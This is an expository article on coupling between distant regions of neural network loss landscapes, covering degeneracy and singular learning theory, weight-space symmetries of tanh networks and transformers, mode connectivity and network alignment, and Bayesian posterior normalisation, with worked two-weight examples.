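# Coupling between distant regions of parameter space in neural network loss landscapes

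## What "distant regions" and "coupling" mean

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs match a collection of examples. If a network has a billion weights, each complete setting of them is a point in a billion-dimensional space, called parameter space or weight space. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the examples. Treating the loss at each point as a height gives the loss landscape. Researchers sometimes say that distant regions of this landscape are coupled, meaning that they affect one another. This can refer to several claims, some of which follow from a few lines of algebra, while others are open questions and the most literal one is false. A network with two weights is enough to illustrate how these claims differ.

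### Weights, loss and slope

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then multiplies the result by a second weight b, so that its output is abx. Parameter space is now a plane, with a along one axis and b along the other. Suppose the right output for every input is the input itself, and suppose the squares of the inputs average 1. The average squared error is then

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

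In the lecture *Joint Moments*, Keating (2024) writes the loss as ℓ(f, D), a number that depends on a network f and a dataset D, and describes training as a search for the weights W that minimize it. This notation is useful because much of the confusion about coupling comes from losing track of D.

The usual search method is gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss for each weight, moves every weight a small step downhill, and repeats. At a = 2 and b = 1, the loss is 1, and the slopes are 2 for a and 4 for b. Moving each weight downhill by 0.05 times its slope changes a to 1.9 and b to 0.8, and reduces the loss to about 0.27. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step and so follows a noisy path.

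The slopes change as the weights move, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how fast. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight alone. An off-diagonal entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes. In the two-weight network that entry is 4ab − 2, which equals 6 at the starting point above. Raising a by 0.01 therefore raises the slope for b by about 0.06.

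### A bowl, a valley and a crossing

Linear regression produces the simplest landscape. If the model outputs ax₁ + bx₂, the right answer is x₁ + 2x₂, and the two inputs are unrelated with squares that average 1, the loss is (a − 1)² + (b − 2)². This is a round bowl with one lowest point. *Dead Directions* (2026), a work on the geometry of statistical models, describes small classical models as having a best fit at an isolated point, where moving in any direction makes the fit worse.

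The network with output abx has no such point. Its loss is zero along the smooth curve ab = 1, which includes (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). This curve is the flat floor of a valley. At (1, 1) all four entries of the Hessian are 2, so the curvature is 4 straight across the valley and zero along it. The weight settings with the lowest loss are called the minimum-loss set, and the freedom to move without changing the loss is called degeneracy. In the interview *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave Filan a larger example. If a loss depends on ten weights but is a sum of only eight squares, two weights are free and the minimum-loss set is a two-dimensional plane.

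If we change the data so that the right output is always zero, the loss becomes a²b², which is zero when either weight is zero. The minimum-loss set then consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. From (2, 0), we can move along the a-axis without raising the loss. From the origin, we can move along either axis without raising the loss, but setting both weights to a nonzero value s raises it to s⁴. The origin is a singularity, a point where the minimum-loss set is not smooth, such as a crossing or a cusp. Every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin, so we cannot distinguish the crossing from a plain that is flat in all directions using second derivatives alone.

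Symmetry explains only part of this freedom. A symmetry is a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged, such as doubling a and halving b. This rescaling accounts for the valley ab = 1, but it does not move the origin, so it cannot explain why two free directions meet there. Murfet told Filan that symmetry is a reasonable first approximation but "really not a sufficient concept". Different places in parameter space can have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, note that many weight settings give the same function, and that the amount of this redundancy varies across parameter space.

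*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) illustrates how to count the weights that still matter, or effective dimensions. In ten dimensions, a point in one flat valley has nine effective dimensions, and a point where two valleys cross has eight. This count is only a rough guide. For two valleys crossing in a plane, it gives zero effective dimensions, even though the loss rises along every diagonal from the crossing. Singular learning theory uses a different measure, the local learning coefficient, which tracks how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance falls.

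A flat, or degenerate, region in a large network is also weak evidence of a nearby singularity where valleys cross. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* analyzes a network of 256 weights that learns to output zero, a case with a well-understood singularity. With any realistic amount of data, the low-loss region is much larger than the singularity alone would predict. The number of examples needed for the prediction to hold grows roughly exponentially with the size of the model.

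### Singular models and singular points

Statisticians apply the word "singular" to a whole model. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix is positive-definite. That matrix measures how sharply the predictions respond to small changes in the weights, and positive-definite means that they respond to changes in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular ("strictly singular" in the paper's wording).

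For the network with output abx and the usual assumption of Gaussian noise, the Fisher matrix has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero for every a and b, so the model is singular whatever the right answers are. However, the right answers do affect whether the minimum-loss set contains a singular point. If the right output is the input, the set is a smooth curve with no singular point, but if the right output is zero, the set has one at the origin.

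Murfet and colleagues call a case "minimally singular" when the loss near every best-fitting point is a sum of squares in fewer variables than there are weights. The minimum-loss set is then a smooth surface. They also show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting. "Neural networks are singular" is therefore a fairly easy theorem about an architecture, and it doesn't show that the minimum-loss set crosses itself anywhere. *Dead Directions* adds to the confusion by using "singular set" for all the exactly fitting weights, smooth or not.

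### Three senses of "distant"

"Distant" most naturally refers to another point in parameter space, meaning a different setting of all the weights. Distance is usually measured in a straight line, which is a poor guide to how differently two networks behave. In a network whose output is proportional to the product of its two weights, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about nine units apart but compute the same function, while moving half a unit from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1) makes the outputs 50% larger.

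"Distant" can also refer to another part of the same network. A language model has components with their own weights, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. An early component and a late one may be dozens of layers apart, but their weights are coordinates of a single point, just as a and b are. Whether the two components are coupled is therefore a question about directions of movement from that point and doesn't involve a second location in the landscape.

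The remaining sense concerns inputs. Adjusting the weights to change a network's behaviour on certain inputs can also change its behaviour on very different ones. Suppose the small network has a third weight c that takes over for negative inputs, so that the output is abx when x is zero or more and cx when x is below zero. Starting from a = b = 1, raising a by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 at x = 1 and by 10 at x = 100, but leaves it unchanged at x = −100. Whether a change spreads depends on which weights the inputs share, and very little on the numerical distance between them. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measure something related by perturbing the weights of a trained network while keeping its overall loss low, and recording which examples' losses vary together.

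The three-weight network also shows why one has to say whether moving in a degenerate direction leaves the whole function unchanged or only the training loss. If the training examples contain only positive inputs, the loss does not depend on c, so the landscape is flat along c. Changing c still alters the network's output on every negative input.

### Why the literal reading fails

For fixed data, the loss is a fixed function of the weights, and training only changes the point at which we evaluate it. In the first example, the loss at (3, 3) is 64 before training and still 64 after a million steps. Moving the weights in one region therefore can't raise or lower the loss in another, although the phrase "distant regions of the loss landscape are coupled", read literally, suggests that it does.

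Two things can make the landscape look as if it moved. The first is random batching. Each step of SGD uses a different sample of examples, so the estimated loss at a given point changes from step to step while the loss on the full dataset stays the same. The second is watching only some of the parameters. When a is 1, someone who watches only b sees the loss (b − 1)², which is lowest at b = 1. After a moves to 2, they see (2b − 1)², which is lowest at b = 0.5 and has four times the curvature. They are seeing a different slice of the same function L(a, b).

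The condition of fixed data matters because in some kinds of reinforcement learning, the network's behaviour determines which examples it trains on next. Changing the weights then changes the data, which changes the loss at every point in parameter space.

### What can be coupled

If moving the weights does not change the loss elsewhere, a sensible claim of coupling must specify what else changes and what responds to that change.

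Sometimes the data changes. If the correct output drops from x to 0.5x, the loss at (1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.25 and the loss at (0.5, 1) falls from 0.25 to 0. The loss at almost every other point in the plane changes too, because all points are evaluated on the same examples. Symmetry ties points together more strictly. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so their losses are equal on any dataset. Neither point influences the other, but knowing the loss at one is enough to know it at the other.

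Probabilities allow a different form of dependence between regions. Bayesian statistics replaces the single trained network with a posterior, a probability distribution over all weight settings that favours low loss more strongly as data increase. The probabilities must add up to 1. If two distant regions have unnormalised probabilities of 1 and 3, they hold 25% and 75% of the total. If new data then triple the first region's unnormalised probability and leave the second's unchanged, each region holds half. The second region has lost a third of its probability, although the loss has not changed at any point inside it. This follows from normalisation alone, which is the main way the geometry of one region can affect the whole space.

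A training run can also connect regions, because it has to pass through some to reach others. Changing the starting point, the order of the batches or the loss along the way can then change the final weights. In the two-weight network, a run that starts near (2, 1) settles where both weights are positive, and one that starts near (−2, −1) settles where both are negative. Claims about noisy training are harder to establish than claims about the posterior, since a posterior has no path to account for. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification so far and that researchers have to test it by experiment.

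The last form is the joint effect of two weight changes, which is a kind of coupling between parts of one network. At (1, 1), the loss is zero. Raising a by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.01, and so does lowering b by 0.1. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would raise the loss to 0.02. It rises to only 0.0001, because the changes nearly cancel in the product ab. Raising both weights by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.0441, more than twice the sum of the separate increases. To second order, the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian accounts for these departures from addition.

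### Where the question came from, and why interpreters care

Jesse Hoogland and Filip Sondej posed the question in its present form in 2023, when they asked how the local geometry of a few isolated points could govern the expected behaviour of learning over the whole landscape. They called this "spooky action at a distance", after Einstein's complaint about quantum mechanics. The puzzle came from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Hoogland had already argued, in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, that singularities are a better explanation than broad basins for why networks do well on new examples. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction to the subject, similarly contrasts the flat valleys of singular models with the parabolic basins of regular ones.

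Hoogland and Sondej suggested that a random walker on crossing valleys lingers at the crossing, but warned that the argument was hand-waving. In the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory*, one participant saw no mechanism that would draw SGD to singular points. Another argued that the usual weighting of each point by its loss already accounts for all the geometry, and asked what the theory adds. That objection has some force against the word "spooky", since a weighted total over the whole space depends on every part of it. It doesn't settle how much a small part can contribute, which is a question about volumes.

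Some of this has practical consequences for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes inside. In the two-weight network, the setting (10, 0.1) does exactly what (1, 1) does, so the size of one weight alone doesn't show how important it is. Similarly, an experiment that disables one component measures its effect only with the other components as they are currently set, and the effect may differ under other settings. A narrow correction to a model's behaviour should also be tested on inputs it was not meant to affect.

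A more ambitious hope is that the shape of the landscape around a trained network contains information about the algorithm the network has learned. Hoogland gives the example of a ReLU network that draws a curve out of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them disappears from the function and can slide freely until it reaches the next joint, so the simpler curve has gained a free direction. Hoogland expects ordinary programming constructs, such as loops and conditional statements, to leave similar traces. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) presents the theory as a way to relate training data to a model's internal structure.

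The evidence from real networks is limited. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe their results as suggestive of a link between degeneracy and how transformers, the networks behind language models, develop during training. Murfet told Filan that transformers with about three million weights passed through four or five distinct stages while learning from text, most of them invisible in the loss curve, but that it was still unclear whether very large models behave the same way.

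## Identical networks far apart, and the low-loss paths between them

Symmetry provides the strictest coupling between distant points in parameter space. In the two-weight network, rescaling slides the weights along the floor of a single valley. A network with interchangeable parts also has copies in separate valleys, with higher ground between them. Two hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and its output, are enough to produce this:

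f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x).

### Swaps and sign flips

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x), where w₁ = 2, v₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and v₂ = 3. Swapping the two neurons' weights moves the network about 3.5 units through parameter space but only reorders the sum, so the output stays the same for every x. Reversing the signs of both w₁ and v₁ also leaves the output unchanged, because reversing the sign of tanh's input reverses the sign of its output, and the two minus signs cancel. For the same reason, reversing the signs of all four weights preserves the function, although it moves the network about 7.5 units from its starting point, to the opposite side of the origin.

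Swapped copies, like rescaled copies, have equal losses on any dataset, so changing the data changes their losses by the same amount. Their slopes also match after the swap, so the slope for w₁ at one point equals the slope for w₂ at the other. Two networks that start as swapped copies and are trained by gradient descent on the same batches therefore remain swapped copies throughout training.

With h hidden neurons, there are h! possible orders and 2^h choices of sign, which give h! × 2^h copies. That is 8 copies for two neurons and about 3.7 billion for ten. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network with one hidden layer has no other copies if none of its neurons is redundant, as Farrugia-Roberts (2023) explains in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. A neuron is redundant if a smaller network could compute the same function, for example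 because its output weight is zero or because another neuron has the same input weights. Almost every weight setting has no redundant neurons.

Swaps and sign flips produce copies of a network at separate points, and a small step from one copy does not lead to another. These symmetries therefore couple distant points without making the landscape flat (degenerate) anywhere. A continuous symmetry such as rescaling also couples distant points, but it does add degeneracy.

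### The symmetries of a transformer

Transformers have a richer set of symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) sort them into four classes, each containing the one before.

The smallest class is permutations, which reorder the neurons of an MLP layer. They leave the network's function unchanged whenever the layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Semi-permutations also allow a unit to be split. A ReLU neuron can become two neurons that carry 30% and 70% of its output, if the layer has room for one more. An attention head can likewise become two heads that share its attention pattern and divide its output between them, because the layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

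Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Many transformers normalise this vector by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, which orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections) leave unchanged. We can therefore rotate everything that the layers write into the stream, undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it, and obtain a network that computes the same function. Models that use the older LayerNorm must first be rewritten to move its centring and scaling into neighbouring weights. The same rotation has to apply throughout the network, because if only one layer rotated its output, the layers that read it would receive the wrong vector.

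The largest class consists of invertible maps, which appear inside attention heads. A head computes attention scores by comparing queries with keys, and the scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. The same is true of the value and output matrices.

Rotations of a residual stream with 256 entries have 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 independent directions, and a head whose queries and keys have 32 entries adds 32² = 1,024 for that pair of matrices alone. Every transformer of this design therefore lies on a large surface of identical copies on which the loss is constant, whatever it has learned. Anyone who counts flat directions to study a learned algorithm has to subtract these first. The count also depends on the training objective, because engineers often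 add a penalty on large weights, which is equal for swapped or rotated copies but differs between rescaled ones.

Mixture-of-experts networks send each input through one or more of several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate decides how much each expert contributes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, identify two symmetries of the gate. Experts can swap places along with their gate weights, and all gate scores can shift by the same amount, since only differences between scores matter. They prove that the gate has no other symmetries if the experts compute sufficiently different functions and the gate weights avoid certain coincidences. The proof does not consider the experts' internal structure, so any symmetries inside them are additional.

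### How a spare neuron joins separate copies

Suppose the data determine f completely, so that the eight copies of the two-neuron network are isolated points of zero loss. If we add a third neuron with v₃ = 0, it contributes nothing to the output, so we can change w₃ until it equals w₁. Neurons 1 and 3 then respond identically, and we can lower v₁ to zero while raising v₃ by the same amount without changing the output. Neuron 1 now contributes nothing, so w₁ is free to move. Repeating this process twice moves neuron 2's weights into the first slot and neuron 1's original weights, now in the third slot, into the second. This swaps the two neurons along a continuous path on which the function stays the same.

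Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a general version. They assume that the smallest network able to reach zero loss does so only at a single point and its permuted copies. Adding one neuron to each layer is then enough to join all the copies into one connected set of zero loss. For a single hidden layer, they show that this set consists of flat pieces that meet one another. There are 12 pieces if the function needs two neurons and the network has three, and 60 if the function needs three and the network has four.

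The places where these pieces meet are singularities. One lies on the path above, at the point where w₃ has just reached w₁ and v₃ is still zero. There we can change w₃ or shift output weight between neurons 1 and 3. Neither move changes the function on its own, but making both at once does. Two free directions therefore cross at this point, as the two axes did in the landscape a²b². The redundancy that connects distant copies also creates the singularities on the paths between them.

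Farrugia-Roberts describes all the parameter settings that compute the same function as a given redundant tanh network, including those that differ by sign flips. If the network has at least one redundant neuron, a path of straight segments connects it to each of these settings. Seven segments are enough at any width if the function needs no more than half of the hidden neurons, because each needed neuron then has an idle one to move into, and all of them can move at the same time. The segments alternate between changing output weights and changing input weights. The path first empties the redundant neurons, copies the needed neurons' input weights into idle slots and transfers their outputs. It then prepares the input weights of the target arrangement, transfers the outputs again, and restores the target's own redundant neurons in two final steps.

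These theorems require exact redundancy, which holds only on a set of weight settings with zero volume. A trained network may come close to that set without reaching it. The seven-segment bound also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, though Farrugia-Roberts expects the broader pattern, that more redundancy brings more connections, to hold in larger architectures.

A connected minimum-loss set can still be hard for training to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks of five neurons to imitate one of four, and only a fraction of 50 random starts reached zero loss. Networks of 45 neurons reached it consistently. Their counts suggest this is because, with few extra neurons, the flat pieces of zero loss are far outnumbered by flat pieces of symmetry-induced critical points, including saddles, where all slopes are zero but the loss is not at its lowest. With many extra neurons,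 the zero-loss pieces outnumber the others.

### Channels that run to infinity

*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes how duplicating a neuron also creates an infinitely long straight line of equal loss. If a neuron with output weight a is split into two with the same input weights, the new output weights can be γa and (1 − γ)a for any number γ, and varying γ traces out the line. If the gradient of the loss was zero before the split, the points on the line are typically saddles.

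Near some of these lines, Martinelli and colleagues found channels in which the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Along a channel, the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions while their input weights become equal, yet the network's function converges. For example, 50 tanh(1.01x) − 50 tanh(0.99x) is about 0.42 at x = 1. With 500 in place of 50 and input weights of 1.001 and 0.999, the result is still about 0.42, although the network has moved more than 600 units in parameter space. Both expressions approximate x times the derivative of tanh at x. In the limit, the pair of neurons becomes an ordinary neuron plus a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate that opens or closes depending on the input.

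Training reaches these channels fairly often. Martinelli and colleagues found them on every regression task they tried, in networks of several depths and with several smooth activation functions, and more often when the target function was rough. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, and a run inside a channel is easy to mistake for one that has reached a flat minimum. A channel is nearly degenerate in one direction but contains no minimum at any finite distance. Two enormous output weights of opposite sign together implement a single unit of modest size, although they can look like two powerful features.

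### Barriers and curved paths

To measure how separate two trained networks are, researchers usually average their weights in varying proportions and watch the loss. For two weight settings θ_A and θ_B, the barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over t from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)] }.

The term in square brackets interpolates between the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a solution that training finds.

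Copies of one network can have a large barrier between them. In the two-neuron example, suppose the only training example is x = 1 and the right answer is f(1), about 2.35. Halfway to the swapped copy, both neurons have an input weight of 1.25 and an output weight of 2, so the output is about 3.39 and the squared error about 1.09. Halfway to the copy with all signs reversed, every weight is zero, and the squared error is about 5.5. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports the same effect in 50 transformers trained on a problem in number theory, all with about 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply along the straight line between each of the 1,225 pairs, to a minimum of 44% on average. The models were functionally equivalent, so these barriers reflect only how each run arranged its weights.

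Curved paths often avoid the barrier. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. discovered this independently in 2018, and later methods have made the paths flatter. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes a method that first moves one network to an intermediate point where its weight variance matches the other network's, and then connects the two. For a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers, the training loss stayed below 0.006 along the whole path. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applies the method to networks that add numbers modulo 97, and the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85% along the path.

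The latter work conjectures that the whole low-loss region for this task is connected. Successful paths between trained networks support the conjecture, but they would not reveal an isolated region that training never finds. Even the simple zero-loss curve ab = 1 is disconnected, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Positive rescalings move a network along its branch, but moving it to the other branch requires reversing both signs. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) relates the number of separate pieces to symmetry in a similar way, under certain conditions.

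Unlike the paths that redundant neurons provide, the paths found in experiments change the network's function while the loss stays low. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) stresses that networks at different points on a mode-connecting curve make different predictions on test examples. A low-loss path shows only that the losses along it are low on the data used to measure them, whereas symmetry couples the losses at two points on every dataset.

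Straight low-loss paths are much rarer than curved ones. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they typically appear when two networks shared the early part of their training, or after someone has rearranged the neurons of one network to match the other. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) gives an approximate formula for networks that forked from a common starting point. If we interpolate only one layer, and Δ is the difference between the two networks' weights in that layer, the barrier at position t is roughly

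½ t(1 − t) Δᵀ[tH_A + (1 − t)H_B]Δ,

where H_A and H_B are the layer's Hessians at the two ends. A difference along a flat direction adds nothing to this estimate, and a difference along a steep one adds a lot. The estimate deteriorates as the networks grow apart, because it leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance.

### Aligning independently trained networks

If much of the barrier comes from the arbitrary order of each network's neurons, permuting one network's neurons to match the other's should remove that part. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) tested this on image classifiers. The barrier fell to zero for sufficiently wide ResNets, but not for those of standard width. Either the search had missed the right permutation or permutations were the wrong symmetry for narrow networks.

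Theus and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers with the wider set of symmetries. They trained small six-layer Vision Transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small six-layer GPT-2-style language models on text from books. They then looked for a copy of the second network whose weights were close to those of the first. Their weight-matching method pairs up neurons and heads with similar weights and computes the best rotation of the residual stream directly. Learned matching starts from that result and keeps adjusting the alignment to reduce the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two. Both methods move the second network in parameter space without changing the function it computes.

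| Alignment method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching neurons by their activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only permutations of the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

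*Loss barriers on test data, from Theus and colleagues*

The barrier between the Vision Transformers vanished, but only when the alignment included rotations. The language models' barrier of 0.41 is still substantial. At that height, the merged model typically gives the correct next token a probability about a third lower than expected from the endpoint losses, compared with nearly 80 times lower without alignment.

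These are strong results about the landscape, but they do not show that training tends to put networks close together. Learned matching uses the training loss to pick one copy out of a very large family, so it shows that a suitable copy exists. However, its corrections were fairly small, mostly refining the rotation and leaving the permutations from weight matching essentially unchanged, which suggests the networks had similar structures to begin with. Theus and colleagues also connected Vision Transformers of different widths, using maps that embed the smaller residual stream in the larger one.

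Alignment works for mixtures of experts too. Tran and colleagues matched the experts of independently trained networks and found straight low-loss paths between the networks, for several designs and datasets.

### Width, neuron identity and the choice of optimizer

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks hardly need alignment. They averaged the weights of independently trained image classifiers without permuting their neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The loss barrier was 0.087 after they rescaled the outputs, which changes a network's confidence but not its choice of class. Permuting the neurons to align them first gave no improvement, and even random permutations did little harm.

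This happens because the two networks barely interfere with each other. In a very wide network, most neurons are nearly inactive, and two training runs tend to use different ones. Suppose that network A uses only the first ten of a thousand ReLU neurons in a hidden layer and network B only the last ten. Averaging the networks' weights halves the input and output weights of each active neuron, so the neuron contributes a quarter of what it did before. The averaged network therefore outputs a quarter of A's output plus a quarter of B's. Apart from the scale, this is an ensemble that averages the two networks' outputs. Ito and colleagues found this pattern in every layer, with the scale halving each time. The pattern depends on how the networks were trained. When they weakened the penalty on large weights from 0.003 to 0.0001, more neurons became active, the two networks interfered, and large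 barriers appeared in the VGG-11 and ResNet-20 classifiers.

Another way to avoid alignment is to build networks whose neurons are not interchangeable, for instance by fixing some weights at random values that are the same in every training run. This formally breaks the permutation symmetry, but in experiments it doesn't always give straight low-loss paths. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, attribute this to the data. If a neuron receives no input from one pixel, it may still recover that pixel's value from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Two neurons with different restrictions can then compute the same features on the images the network actually receives, and so remain interchangeable.

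They measure this with a realization cost, the smallest weight norm that a neuron needs to compute a given feature on the available inputs. If the inputs lie in a k-dimensional space, a neuron's behaviour on them depends on k numbers, which form a vector a. The neuron's fixed weights correspond to a vector v in the same space, and its cost is the distance from v to a, with some directions weighted more heavily than others. Training tends to favour small weights, so if one assignment of features to neurons has a clearly lower total cost than every other, separate runs should give each neuron the same role, and their weights can be averaged directly. If the total costs are nearly equal, the symmetry between neurons survives in practice, but as a symmetry of the loss rather than of the function, because the swapped networks may disagree on inputs unlike the training data.

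The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates, also matters. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard choice for large models, with the newer Muon. With a penalty on large weights, AdamW tends towards solutions that limit the largest single weight. Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any input. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the zero-loss solutions under each limit form a connected set if the network is wide enough.

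In a narrow network, AdamW and Muon can favour disconnected sets of solutions. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset in which every input x is paired with its opposite, −x, and train a network with only two neurons. A ReLU neuron that responds to x outputs zero on −x, so each neuron has to handle one member of every pair. To switch from one member to the other, a neuron must pass through a point where it responds to neither, and the network then outputs zero on one of the two inputs and gets it wrong. For a suitable dataset of this kind, the two optimizers favour different divisions of the inputs between the neurons, and every path between their solutions, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½.

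Small GPT-2 models show no such separation. Zhang and colleagues started from the alignment method of Theus and colleagues, then allowed the path one bend and trained its position. Between two AdamW models trained on books, this lowered the barrier from 0.34 to 0.05, and between two Muon models from 0.32 to 0.04. A low-loss path also connected AdamW and Muon models.

### Whether a low-loss path means a shared mechanism

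Interpretability researchers would like to use these paths to decide whether two networks work in the same way. A linear model with two weights shows why this can fail. Its output is ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ describes the shape of an object and x₂ its background. In the training data the two are always equal, and the right answer is x₁. The weights (a, b) = (1, 0) use only the shape, and (0, 1) use only the background. Both settings have zero loss, and so does every point on the straight line between them. But given a familiar shape on an unfamiliar background, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

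In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with a small box added at a position that gave away the correct class. These networks learned to rely on the box, while networks trained on the plain images ignored it. The two kinds of network could be connected by a simple curved path of low loss, but not by a straight one, even after permuting neurons. Lubana and colleagues also argue from earlier theorems that if a network is large enough, some low-loss path always connects two solutions, whatever mechanisms they use, so finding a curved path is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

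Lubana and colleagues conjecture a more informative rule for straight paths: if no symmetry can remove the barrier between two networks, the networks must use different mechanisms. They do not claim the reverse, and point out that any two solutions of a linear regression have a straight low-loss path between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that the absence of a barrier does not guarantee the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues also define "mechanism" narrowly, counting two networks as similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. Two such networks could still carry out different internal computations.

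Even the conjectured direction is hard to apply, because it requires knowing that no alignment would work. A search can only give an upper bound on the lowest possible barrier. Theus and colleagues reduced the barrier between the same two language models from 4.04 to 0.41 by using a better alignment method, without changing either model's mechanism. A barrier that remains after alignment is a reason to look for a difference in mechanism, but it could also mean that the search missed a better alignment.

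Some evidence suggests that barriers track real differences when networks start from the same pretrained model, where alignment is less of an issue. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks and found that the models fell into clusters, with straight low-loss paths within each cluster but not between clusters. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster largely ignored word order when tested on unfamiliar kinds of sentences, and another relied on shortcuts based on syntax. The barriers helped reveal this difference, which ordinary test scores would have hidden.

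In the wide networks of Ito and colleagues, a barrier can vanish for a reason unrelated to mechanism. The average of two such networks performs well because it runs both side by side, using different neurons. Ito and colleagues did not compare networks that relied on different cues, so it is not known whether those would average equally well. The language models of Zhang and colleagues also changed internally along low-loss paths. Between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 while the stable rank of one weight matrix, a measure of how evenly it spreads its effect over different directions, rose from about 61 to 140. Models in the middle of such paths also did better on unfamiliar text than the losses at the two ends would predict, so the function had changed too.

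A more direct test is to compare the networks on inputs for which the suspected mechanisms give different outputs. This matters most after fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues took a network trained on images of which 60% contained the telltale box, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The fine-tuned network still relied on the box. It classified 76% of images without boxes correctly, but only 24% when the box was put in a random position. They then added two terms to the fine-tuning loss. One rewarded a loss barrier on the straight line back to the original network, and the other encouraged similar internal representations for images with and without the box. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73%. Both terms were needed, because the barrier pushed the network away from its old mechanism and the second term steered it towards one that ignored the box.

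## How local geometry sets probabilities across the whole space

A posterior relates the probabilities of distant networks, whereas symmetries and low-loss paths relate their losses. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this holds even for networks that no low-loss path connects. A region's share of the total depends on how low its loss gets and how much of its volume has a loss close to that minimum. Degeneracy increases the share by adding to that volume.

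### The posterior and its normalising constant

Suppose that a network assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss L_n(w) is then the average, over n training examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. (With Gaussian noise of a fixed size, this is the squared error up to a constant and a change of scale.) The quantity exp(−nL_n(w)) is the probability that the network assigns to all n right answers together. Bayes' rule multiplies it by a prior φ(w), which describes how plausible each weight setting was before the data arrived. Integrating the product over a region U gives the region's unnormalised weight:

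Z_n(U) = ∫_U exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

The posterior probability of a region U is Z_n(U) / Z_n(W), where W is the whole parameter space. The rest of the landscape affects this probability only through the normalising constant, Z_n(W).

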